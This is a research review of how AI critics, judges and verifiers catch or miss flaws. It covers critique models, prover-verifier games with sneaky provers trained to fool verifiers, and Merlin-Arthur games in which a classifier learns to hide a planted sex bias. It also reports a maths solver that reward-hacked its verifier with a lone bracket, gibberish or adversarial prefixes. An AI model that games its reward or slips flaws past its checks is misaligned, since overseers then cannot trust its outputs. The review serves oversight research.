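A critic is most useful when it notices what the judge overlooks. Suppose a judge would overlook 30 of 100 shortcuts but would recognise any of them once it was pointed out. A critic that also misses 30, independently of the judge, will on average point out 21 of the judge's 30, leaving nine undetected. A critic that misses the same 30 as the judge is just as skilled, but it adds nothing because all 30 still go undetected.

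Missed flaws are the more common failure. In 14 of the 20 sets of debate and consultancy results that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, at least 70% of the judge's errors came from endorsing wrong answers. A judge that accepts the critic's claims without checking them, as some of their judges did, also misses the flaws that the critic misses.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) explains that models from one family may overlook the same errors because they often have similar training data and the same gaps in their knowledge. One GPT model may therefore give a high score to another's faulty clinical text.

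*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. An overseer who chooses a more capable critic from another developer may therefore get less independence than expected.

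Kim, Garg and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others. A judge that shares a model's mistake marks the wrong answer as correct, so the judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

More recent studies have found similar patterns. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas correlations among human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could foresee shifts every forecaster's error in the same direction. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge, but could not determine whether shared training, ambiguous grading rules or something else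 was responsible.

An opponent might still help if at least one model has the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A debate would let a lone correct model argue for its answer instead of being outvoted. The judge would then have to recognise the better argument, even though most models chose the wrong option.

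A shared preference may be harder to overcome than a shared mistake. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by AI systems. A judge model from the Qwen family rated GPT-5.2's drafts far above the human ones for overall usefulness, at 2,490 versus 310 on the Elo scale, which is based on head-to-head comparisons. The researchers suspect that it mistook the fluent style of language models for quality. If so, the judge relied on a shortcut that another company's model had satisfied. A critic with the same preference would find nothing wrong with such a draft, and a critic that noticed the problem would still have to persuade a judge that favored the style.

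Most of this evidence concerns shared wrong answers, which may have other causes, such as misleading questions. The two language inference classifiers that Ravuru and Srivastava examined allow a more direct comparison. One relied on nine of the ten suspect patterns and the other on six, so they shared at least five. But the first relied on at least three that the second did not.

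## Do critique models find flaws that reviewers missed?

Critique models have found flaws that human reviewers missed, including some that nobody had deliberately inserted. Nearly all of these were flaws in individual answers. Some newer critique models also flag correct answers that rest on invalid steps, but they identify the faulty step, not the shortcut that led to it.

### How developers train critics

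The simplest method is to train a model to imitate human critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models on human-written critiques of short summaries. They acknowledge that such a model is unlikely to write a critique that no human labeller would have written.

Training on ratings loosens this limit, because a rater can reward a criticism they would not have thought of. But the rater must be able to tell whether the criticism is right, so McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into programs. A rater who knows about a bug can easily see which critiques mention it. Raters agreed with one another more often when they had a known bug to refer to, and critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse. To make the bugs subtle, the researchers asked contractors to check that an existing critic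 missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

The critic learned not to report many types of error because the contractors rarely inserted them. They are also unlikely to have inserted many flaws of a type that nobody anticipated.

Another approach rewards the critic for reaching the right verdict. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic of mathematical proofs on scores from experts, who gave 1 to a rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors and 0 to one with a fatal error. If the expert's score is s and the critic's is s′, the critic earns

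1 − |s′ − s|.

Nobody has to list the possible errors in advance, but the critic can earn the full reward even if the error it reports is invented. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it divides by zero. A critic that gives it 0 but objects only to a correct line of algebra still earns a reward of 1. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the score, and multiplied the critic's reward by this model's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores stayed as accurate. The second model's ratings were used both to train the critic and to measure its improvement, so the true improvement may be smaller.

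Other methods reward critics partly for how the solver's answer changes. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards the critic for correct verdicts and for critiques that help the solver improve. *Critique-RL* (2025) first trains a critic to tell right answers from wrong ones, then to make useful suggestions. *ReCrit* (2026) gives the largest reward when a wrong answer becomes right after criticism, and the largest penalty when a right answer becomes wrong. It gives a small reward when a right answer stays right, whatever the reasoning behind it. The critic therefore gets no extra reward for pointing out that a right answer depends on a shortcut, and it risks the penalty if the solver then switches to a wrong answer.

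### Missed flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to find as many faults as they could in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from a model. Labellers found about 50% more faults with the critiques. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% when they worked alone. Most of the extra faults were minor, and the largest increase was in complaints about missing information.

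Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers recorded the flaw they had hidden in each. Other labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The writers also counted valid criticisms that were new to them. Labellers made 0.24 of these per summary with assistance and 0.18 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The critic clearly helped people find planted flaws, but the evidence that it helped with unplanned ones is weak.

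### Detecting a flaw without naming it

A model may be able to detect a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. To test for this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then compared two ways of choosing between them. In the first, the model picked the answer it rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model criticised both answers, and a person's assessment of those criticisms decided the choice. If the first method picks better answers, the model seems to detect flaws that its critiques leave out.

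This was true for summaries and a logic task, but not for addition or reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap was about the same in small and large models.

Part of the gap may come from a shortcut. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise a labeller's writing style and infer that this labeller's summaries tend to have more flaws. It would then rate a summary as flawed without detecting any particular flaw to report.

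A critic can also catch flaws that a detector misses. McAleese and colleagues trained a separate detector to tell whether a contractor had altered a program. Among the 10% of cases where the detector was most confidently wrong, the critic still caught about 54% of the inserted bugs.

### Natural bugs and "flawless" answers

Raters preferred the critiques of OpenAI's critic to those of paid contractors more than 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on programs with natural bugs, which a model had made by itself. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular software library.

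One task was to write a function that opens files only inside the directory "/safedir". The program checked whether the file's path began with that text. The critic flagged that files in a similarly named directory, such as "/safedir_private", would also pass. This is a real security flaw that a reader could easily overlook.

However, an earlier reviewer had already found the natural bugs in this comparison. The critic's success shows that it noticed bugs a second reviewer missed, but not that it can find bugs nobody knew about.

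Another test avoids this problem. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Whenever the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique, and in 24% of these cases they substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic found hundreds of errors, even though it had been trained on code and most of the tasks did not involve code.

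This is the closest any critic described here has come to an unanticipated discovery, since nobody had planted the errors and the first reviewer had found none. But McAleese and colleagues do not say what kinds of errors these were, or whether any recurred across answers. The critic examined one answer at a time, so someone would have had to compare the hundreds of critiques to notice a pattern.

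The two percentages are also hard to compare because the 24% refers to answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% seems to refer to "flawless" answers in general. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critic's choice of answers, which would still be useful to an overseer. Some may also come from reviewers who accepted a mistaken critique.

But the critic made no significant difference when contractors had to choose between a working and a failing solution to a difficult competition problem. The researchers had generated many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, and a single critique was not enough for the contractors to spot the bugs.

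### Invented flaws

In the "/safedir" example, the critic also flagged the program for only being able to read files, although the task required nothing else. Critics often exaggerate problems or report ones that don't exist. Elasky and colleagues found that critics on programming tasks reported nonexistent bugs because they worked through the code incorrectly.

A longer critique is more likely to include a real bug and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

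reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised.

A larger k produces more thorough critiques but also more false alarms. Contractors working alone invented the fewest problems. When they edited the critic's review instead, the results were about as thorough as the critic's but contained fewer invented or trivial problems.

OpenAI's newer code reviewer, which handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day by October 2025, deliberately reports less. Trębacz explains that the aim is to report findings with a high expected value:

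P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct warning saves an hour, checking any warning takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A warning with a 50% chance of being correct then saves 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes on average. One with a 10% chance saves 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes, so the reviewer should not post it. This makes sense for a busy programmer, and code authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the comments. But the first sign of an unfamiliar kind of flaw may well seem to have only a 10% chance of being correct, so an overseer searching for unanticipated problems would want to see less likely warnings too.

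The reviewer can also read the whole codebase and run programs. In tests with an earlier model, this access led to more critical findings and fewer false alarms. But the reviewer, which is the same underlying model as OpenAI's coding agent, found a smaller share of the known bugs in the agent's code than in code written by people. This could be because the reviewer and the agent share weaknesses, or because the agent's bugs were harder to find.

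Some of a critique model's apparent false alarms point to real errors. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined proofs that a dataset labelled correct but a model had rejected. When the model was GPT-5-mini or stronger, most of these proofs contained critical errors that the dataset's annotators had missed. Smaller models raised many baseless objections. As with the "flawless" answers, nobody had planted these errors, and each was a fault in a single proof.

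A test that treats its labels as final would have counted these discoveries as mistakes. Trębacz acknowledges a similar limitation in one of OpenAI's tests, which contains only bugs that people had already found. If the reviewer reports something new, the test cannot show whether the report is correct.

### Did the critic find the actual flaw?

*FindTheFlaws* allows a stricter test because experts recorded what was wrong with each flawed solution. In medicine, Recchia and colleagues used GPT-4's mistakes on difficult exam questions, which clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes reviewing. In science, GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and specialists, most with doctorates, made many of these subtler. In law, surgery and Lojban, two or three experts checked every sentence of model-written arguments.

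In the programming set, GPT-4 wrote arguments for and against the correctness of 648 programs, and two programmers looked for faults in each argument. A critic then had to assess the argument as well as the program.

The table shows how often the best model named the same flaw as the experts. The human figures come from other experts doing the same task.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
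|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 80% | 34% |
| Science solutions | 69% | not tested |
| Mathematics and related subjects | 87% | not tested |
| Law | 82% | 59% |
| Surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments with the wrong verdict on a program | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict on a program | 40% | 26% |

A model could correctly judge that a solution was flawed without correctly explaining why. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the error.

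The last row is the most relevant to shortcuts, because an argument in this group might correctly conclude that a program has a bug but blame the wrong line. Recchia and colleagues found that both models and people often missed subtle errors in arguments with the right conclusion. The programmers had found problems in about half (323 of 648) of the arguments for the correct verdict.

The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. The low human score suggests that experts often disagree about what is wrong with such an argument. Another model decided whether each answer matched the expert's description, so a critic that found a real flaw other than the one the expert described would have received no credit.

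### Right answers with bad reasons

Critics of mathematical proofs routinely object to bad arguments for true conclusions. Exercises normally ask for a proof of something true, so when Shao and colleagues' critic correctly gives a proof a score of 0, the flaw is usually in the argument rather than the conclusion.

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for problems with a final answer. They call a solution a "flawed positive" if its answer is correct but at least one written step is logically invalid, for example because the model guessed or jumped to the result. A larger model, used as a judge, classified 20–40% of the solutions with correct answers from three models as flawed positives.

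Their critic sees the correct answer and looks for the first invalid step. It earns 1 for correctly deciding whether there is one and −1 for a wrong decision. When it correctly reports a flaw, it also loses

|t′ − t| / n,

where t is the position of the first invalid step, t′ is the position the critic gives, and n is the number of steps. If the error is in step 4 of 10 and the critic blames step 7, it earns 0.7. This discourages a critic from guessing that something is wrong without finding it.

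On a test set of solutions with correct answers, the critic caught 91.4% of the flawed ones, and 87.5% of its objections were justified. Before this training, the same model had caught 97.9%, but only 69.4% of its objections were justified, partly because it flagged trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions. The training labels came from the larger judge model, so the critic may miss some of the same flaws that the judge misses.

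Ding and colleagues then trained solvers with a lower reward for correct answers whose reasoning the critic marked as flawed. On one mathematics competition, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 15.5% to 7.1%. On multiple-choice science questions, it fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%. People who checked 20 correct science answers from each solver found flaws in 10 from the solver trained without the new reward and 7 from the solver trained with it, but this sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

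Stronger models also reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used 32 questions for which all of a weaker model's correct answers had relied on unsound reasoning. The reasoning was unsound in four of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and in 12 of o4-mini's 25.

These critics catch correct answers supported by bad reasoning, but they do not identify the shortcut behind the answer. If a solver jumps to the correct option, the critic can flag that step 4 does not follow from step 3. It cannot determine from the solution whether the solver remembered the answer, chose the option because it was unusually specific, or left out valid steps. The researchers had also named guessing and jumping as problems beforehand, so each objection is at best a new example of a flaw they already knew about.

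Rewarding a solver for high scores from a critic can make flaws harder to see. When Ding and colleagues tried a reward based on the share of steps before the first error, the solver learned to skip steps in which it had low confidence. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automated checking, describes a solver trained to get high scores from a model that grades individual steps. When researchers rephrased its solutions, 43% of the gain in its score disappeared, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the wording.

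Shortcuts that the written reasoning never mentions are even harder to detect. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people and models detect contradictions, invented statements and omissions in written reasoning. Both found omissions hardest, probably because there is no line to point to. Prompting models to look for omissions helped them find more but produced more false alarms. The critics in these studies also judged one answer at a time, so they could not have compared two loan applications that differed only in the applicant's religion.

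## Do prover-verifier games expose what a verifier wrongly relies on?

A prover-verifier game may reveal a shortcut that the verifier itself relies on. Suppose a verifier has learned to accept neatly laid-out solutions because most of the neat ones in its training data were correct. A test set with the same pattern would not reveal this. But a prover rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts will do better if those solutions are neat. Training reinforces whatever works, so the prover can learn to write neatly even if neither it nor its designers have identified neatness as a weakness. The prover also writes its own counterexamples, so they don't have to be in an existing pool. In the earlier example of a classifier that tells cats from dogs by colour, a search could find the fault only if the pool contained white dogs.

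### One round of training

In each round, Kirchner and colleagues first trained the verifier to score correct solutions higher than incorrect solutions to the same problem. They then held the verifier fixed and trained the prover, a single model prompted to be either helpful or sneaky.

For each problem, the prover writes several solutions in one role, and the researchers measure each verifier score relative to the average for that group. A solution at or below the average earns −1 whatever its answer. A solution above the average earns its relative score if its answer suits the role, and loses the same amount if it does not. Four solutions might earn the following rewards:

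| Verifier score relative to average | Answer | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | Wrong | −3 | +3 |
| +1 | Right | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | Right | −1 | −1 |
| −3 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

In the next round, the verifier starts again from its original weights and trains on a mixture that includes the newest provers' solutions. Wrong solutions that fooled the previous verifier can then become labelled examples for the next one. The labels come from known answers, so nobody has to work out why a solution was persuasive. The game can therefore train a shortcut out of the verifier without anyone learning what it was, unless somebody reads the solutions that fooled it.

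### What the sneaky prover found

One problem in the 2024 experiments asked how many of 120 glasses of lemonade were left after Alex had sold 60% of them. The verifier gave a high score to an early solution that discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and possible pressure from Alex's relatives but never worked out the number. In a later round, a solution to a problem about paint was sound in almost every step, but it divided 1,150 square feet by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer was four gallons when three would do.

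The first solution suggests that the verifier was rewarding something other than correct arithmetic. The second may show only that a small model is bad at division, which is a weakness but not a shortcut. As the flaws became subtler, they probably revealed less about what the verifier wrongly relied on.

The flaws in the sneaky solutions also became confined to a small part of the text. When GPT-4 rated short passages of these solutions, the average rating rose from round to round, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low.

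Fooling the verifier took more training steps in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues tested this with separate provers that either had only the sneaky role or tried to maximise the verifier's score. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fifth round. The researchers caution that their set of attacks was far from complete.

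In a pilot with ten contractors, people with a time limit also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month and may have learned or tired. In a larger study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each of the helpful prover's solutions, and they became faster and more accurate as training progressed. The evidence that the game makes honest solutions easier to check is therefore stronger than the evidence about deceptive ones.

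### A shortcut created by the game

The game can also give the verifier a new shortcut. The helpful prover's solutions are mostly correct and the sneaky prover's are mostly wrong, so a verifier can do well by recognising which prover wrote a solution. If the provers write in different styles, this may be easier than checking the mathematics.

To look for this problem, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to tell the provers apart. By the end of the first round, its AUC was close to 1, so surface features revealed which prover had written an answer. In the last round, its AUC stayed near 0.5, no better than chance. Under an alternative reward, which gave a fixed penalty to every answer that didn't suit the prover's role, the provers remained easy to distinguish and the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool.

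The researchers found this shortcut by testing for a cue they had thought of. The game creates an incentive to remove the shortcut, since a sneaky prover gains by imitating the helpful style, but that incentive was not enough under the alternative reward.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

The mathematical case for these games relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here the verifier, commits to a strategy first, knowing that the others will respond as well as they can. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if provers can produce any solution at all, such an equilibrium exists exactly when completeness and soundness are achievable. A sound verifier accepts no wrong answer, so it has no shortcut that a prover could use to get one accepted.

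However, a verifier could be sound without checking the argument, by ignoring the proof and solving every problem itself. It would then accept a nonsensical proof that ended in the right answer.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (February 2026) proves a similar result for a game that leaves the solver unchanged and trains a translator to explain its answers. An outcome of this game is an equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's final answer and the proofs meet the completeness and soundness conditions. Completeness here requires the verifier to accept the translator's proof whenever the solver's answer is correct, but it does not require the solver to always be correct.

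In the experiments, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. The ordinary prover may have scored lower partly because it could not reason before writing its proof. The researchers did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

This separation is a drawback for an overseer looking for shortcuts in the solver, because "faithful" refers only to the final answer. If the solver picked an answer option because it was unusually specific, the translator would still be rewarded for a convincing proof, and the verifier would have no grounds for rejecting it.

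*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) puts prover-verifier games and debate into a common mathematical framework. Hammond and Adam-Day show that when a prover sends only one message, there are problems for which reaching an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. They argue that Kirchner's experiments share the limits of this one-message design. Their alternative lets the verifier ask questions over several turns and trains it to minimise its worst error instead of its average error. They prove that the equilibria of this game correspond to valid proof systems.

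A verifier can have a low average error and still fail every time a rare cue appears, so the worst case matters for shortcuts. Hammond and Adam-Day tested their games on Python programs, using GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Half the programs contained a bug that a model had inserted, typically by changing about seven characters. All the games improved accuracy modestly over a verifier trained alone, and the two with open questioning improved it most, by about 11%. Most also reduced the share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. That measure can detect a persistent failure, but finding the cause would still require comparing the misjudged programs.

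### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Another family of games makes the classifier's evidence visible. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the classifier, Arthur, sees only a small part of the input, such as a few pixels, and either names a class or answers "Don't know". Merlin chooses a part to lead Arthur to the right class, while Morgana chooses a part of the same input to lead him to a wrong one. Arthur does not know which of them chose the part he sees.

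Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can agree on a meaningless code. Suppose they must sort pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and both kinds show sea and sky equally often. Merlin could show Arthur a patch of sea from every boat picture and a patch of sky from every island picture. Arthur would be right every time, although neither patch is evidence for either class. An overseer who saw the patches might conclude that the classifier recognises boats by the sea.

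Morgana can break this code by showing Arthur the sky from a boat picture, which makes him answer "island". Arthur's best response is to say "Don't know" to both patches. Merlin then has to show something that appears in only one class, such as part of the boat, even if nobody suspected the code.

Completeness is the share of inputs that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's selections. Soundness is the share on which Morgana fails to make him name the wrong class. Both can be measured on test data, and Wäldchen and colleagues use them to calculate how informative Merlin's selections must be.

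### A code that survives the adversary

Some codes are harder to break, as in an example with 14 pictures in two classes. Class A has six pictures with one fruit each, all different, and one picture with six different fish. Class B has six pictures with one of those fish each, and one picture with all six fruits. Merlin and Arthur agree that any fruit means A and any fish means B.

This code works for 12 of the 14 pictures. Yet the banana Merlin shows Arthur is not itself evidence of the class, because exactly one picture in each class contains a banana. Morgana can exploit the code only in the two crowded pictures, for example by showing Arthur a banana from the class B picture with six fruits. Completeness and soundness are both 6/7, or about 86%, even though no individual feature indicates the class.

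Wäldchen and colleagues measure the quality of a feature by its precision. Take a picture, let Merlin choose a feature from it, and then draw another picture at random from those that contain the same feature. Precision is the probability that the two pictures belong to the same class, averaged over the dataset. In the fish-and-fruit example it is 50%. Their main theorem states that

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

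Here ε_c is Arthur's error rate with Merlin and ε_s is Morgana's success rate, each measured on the class where it is higher. B is the ratio of the larger class's size to the smaller's. α compares Morgana's skill with Merlin's, based on how often she finds a persuasive feature in pictures that contain one of the features he uses.

The last quantity, κ, is the asymmetric feature correlation. It measures how far a set of features can be spread across many inputs in one class but concentrated in a few in the other. Each fish appears in one-sixth of the class B pictures that contain fish. In class A, only one picture contains fish, and it contains all of them, so the corresponding fraction is 1. The ratio of the two fractions is 6, which is the value of κ for the whole dataset.

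With κ = 6, the theorem guarantees a precision of at least 36%, which is consistent with the true 50%. Anyone who assumed κ = 1 would calculate a guarantee of 71% and wrongly conclude that the features were informative. The assumption matters even when the measured errors are tiny. If ε_c and ε_s are both 1%, the classes are the same size and Morgana is as skilled as Merlin, the guarantee changes as follows:

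| κ | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 49% |

When two classes are equally common, learning which one an input belongs to gives one bit of information. At 98% precision, Merlin's features provide at least 0.86 bits about the class on average. At 50% precision, this lower bound falls to zero.

Nobody knows how to confirm that κ is small for a realistic dataset. κ can't exceed the number of features in a single input, but if any set of pixels counts as a feature, that number doubles with every extra pixel. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that even where a code like the fish-and-fruit one exists, it would be computationally hard for Merlin to find.

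They compared the guarantee with measured precision on two pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. For each feature Merlin chose, they looked for other images with the same pixels and checked which digit those images showed. When they assumed moderate κ and α, the measured precision was always above the guarantee. The guarantee was close to the measured value when Merlin could show many pixels, but far below it when he could show few. This supports the assumption for two small, simple tasks.

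### Correlations that are really in the data

In another experiment, Wäldchen and colleagues tried to make the classifier conceal its reasons. Using American census records, they trained it to accept men and reject women on the basis of a single feature from each record, and penalised Merlin for choosing "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin learned to signal the person's sex through the choice of feature, showing Arthur "education" for men and "working hours" for women.

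With Morgana in the game, the players could no longer discriminate while concealing the reason. Under the same penalty, Merlin went back to showing "sex". Under a larger penalty he hid it, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance.

The researchers planted the bias themselves. They also removed "marital status" and "relationship" from the records because both correlate strongly with sex. When they left these in, Merlin could use them to convey a person's sex. Morgana can break a code that the players invent, but she cannot prevent this because the correlation is really in the data.

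The metal token on a chest X-ray is a correlation of this second kind. If the token appears mostly on images labelled as pneumonia, Merlin can show it to Arthur, and Morgana will rarely find one on a healthy patient's image. The game would therefore leave the shortcut in place. Anyone who looked at Merlin's selections would see the token, even if they had never suspected it, but they would still have to recognise that it is not a medical reason for the diagnosis.

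### Selecting concepts instead of pixels

Merlin's selections are hard to interpret when they are scattered pixels, and the original game works badly on large images. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) has Merlin and Morgana select concepts instead, such as "small cube" or a phrase that matches the picture. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, completeness rose from 15% with pixels to 83% with concepts, and Morgana almost never succeeded.

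They also tested the method on shortcuts, using computer-generated scenes in which an irrelevant attribute, such as the colour grey, is correlated with a class in the training data but not in the test data. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when the shortcut disappeared, both for this method and for a classifier that uses the same concepts without a game.

| Share of training images without the shortcut | Three classes: no game | Three classes: game | Seven classes: no game | Seven classes: game |
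|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.7 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| 1% | 4.3 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Turan and colleagues' figures show their method with the highest test accuracy in every setting but one, although they write that it was highest in all of them. In that setting, with three classes and no clean images, it scored 94.2% and the other classifier scored 95.0%. The game made no consistent difference when the training data contained no exceptions to the shortcut, but it helped on both datasets with only 105 clean images, 1% of the total. A plausible explanation is that Morgana can use the cue to mislead Arthur only if it appears with the wrong class in a few images.

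An overseer might be able to supply such images without naming the shortcut, for example by adding X-rays from another hospital. But Merlin can only select concepts that the underlying system represents, so he could not select a shortcut outside that vocabulary. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data, and they treat the theory as motivation for their method rather than a measured guarantee.

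*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) adapts the game to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Merlin supplies a text that supports the correct answer, and Morgana supplies a misleading one. Parcalabescu, one of the developers, explains that Morgana removes the relevant evidence, so Arthur should decline to answer. If he answers anyway, he must be relying on something else, such as memory or an irrelevant cue. This resembles a counterfactual test that changes the evidence. It can show that Arthur did not need the evidence, but not what he used instead.

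### A single bracket as an answer

The clearest example of an unforeseen exploit comes from ordinary training with a verifier, where no model was assigned to expose faults. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to solve mathematics problems. A rule-based program compared each answer with the known solution. When the program rejected an answer, a small verifier model decided whether it was still equivalent to the solution, as 45° is to π/4.

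Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned one of these verifiers to make it more accurate. On a fixed set of difficult cases, it then recognised 62% of correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But after about 450 training steps with this verifier, the solver's reward jumped without a matching improvement on mathematics tests.

To investigate, the researchers used GPT-4o as a second judge. At each checkpoint, it compared the solver's answers to 1,000 training questions with the known solutions. The rewards from the verifier and GPT-4o had been close, but now the verifier's rose while GPT-4o's fell steeply. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the solver was often submitting a single symbol, such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier was accepting them.

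Researchers already knew that models exploit flawed rewards, but nobody had specified these patterns or suspected an opening bracket in particular. The solver didn't need to understand the verifier to find them. It tried many outputs, and training made the successful ones more common until they dominated. As a result, a weakness that might otherwise have appeared once in thousands of answers became obvious.

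The researchers also had to notice the exploit, which they did because they had a second judge and known solutions, and because the exploit was obviously absurd. If the verifier had instead given higher scores to a confident tone, and GPT-4o had done the same, the two rewards might have risen together.

Huang and colleagues then tested verifiers directly with 13 kinds of trick answer, based partly on what the solver had found. The table shows how often three of these tricks succeeded. An adversarial prefix is text placed at the start of an answer, such as a claim that the answer is known to be correct.

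| Verifier | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Adversarial prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small verifier before fine-tuning | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| Same verifier after fine-tuning | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The first row shows that optimisation can miss shortcuts. Before fine-tuning, the small verifier accepted empty symbols almost a quarter of the time, yet a solver trained against it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their solver was too weak to find the trick. The fault was found by testing a list of suspected shortcuts, although some of the ideas on that list had come from optimisation.

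The most resistant verifier, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. Huang and colleagues think written reasoning gives an attacker more to manipulate. When they trained a solver against xVerify-3B, the verifier's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. This is encouraging, but the small verifier had also gone through a training run without being exploited before direct testing exposed its weakness.

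## Does red-teaming find failures it was not told to look for?

The solver found the single bracket that fooled a verifier through an open search, in which it could submit any text. Red-teaming runs such searches on purpose. It often finds specific failures that nobody had named, but people usually decide beforehand what kinds of failure it can find.

Most red-teaming systems search only for prompts. People decide in advance what counts as a failure and how the judge will score responses. They often describe the failures with a list of categories or some seeds (starting examples or instructions).

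### Paying people to beat a classifier

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a game in which people were the adversaries of two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content, of the kind that keeps advertisements off offensive web pages. Fewer than 0.1% of pages contain hate speech. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a reviewer checking pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it passed as harmless. Reviewers can save effort by checking pages where the classifier's confidence is low, but they will then miss the errors it makes with high confidence.

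Workers recruited online submitted the addresses of web pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each error that a trusted reviewer confirmed.

The researchers had to change the rules several times. At first, workers waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers added instant feedback from the classifier, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged as hateful, because these were easier to find, so the researchers set a separate task for each kind of error. Finally, they made the bonus proportional to the classifier's confidence, so that a worker earned the full 50 cents only if the classifier was wrong and certain.

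With these rules, 27% of the pages submitted for the hate speech classifier exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages in a random sample spread evenly across confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless.

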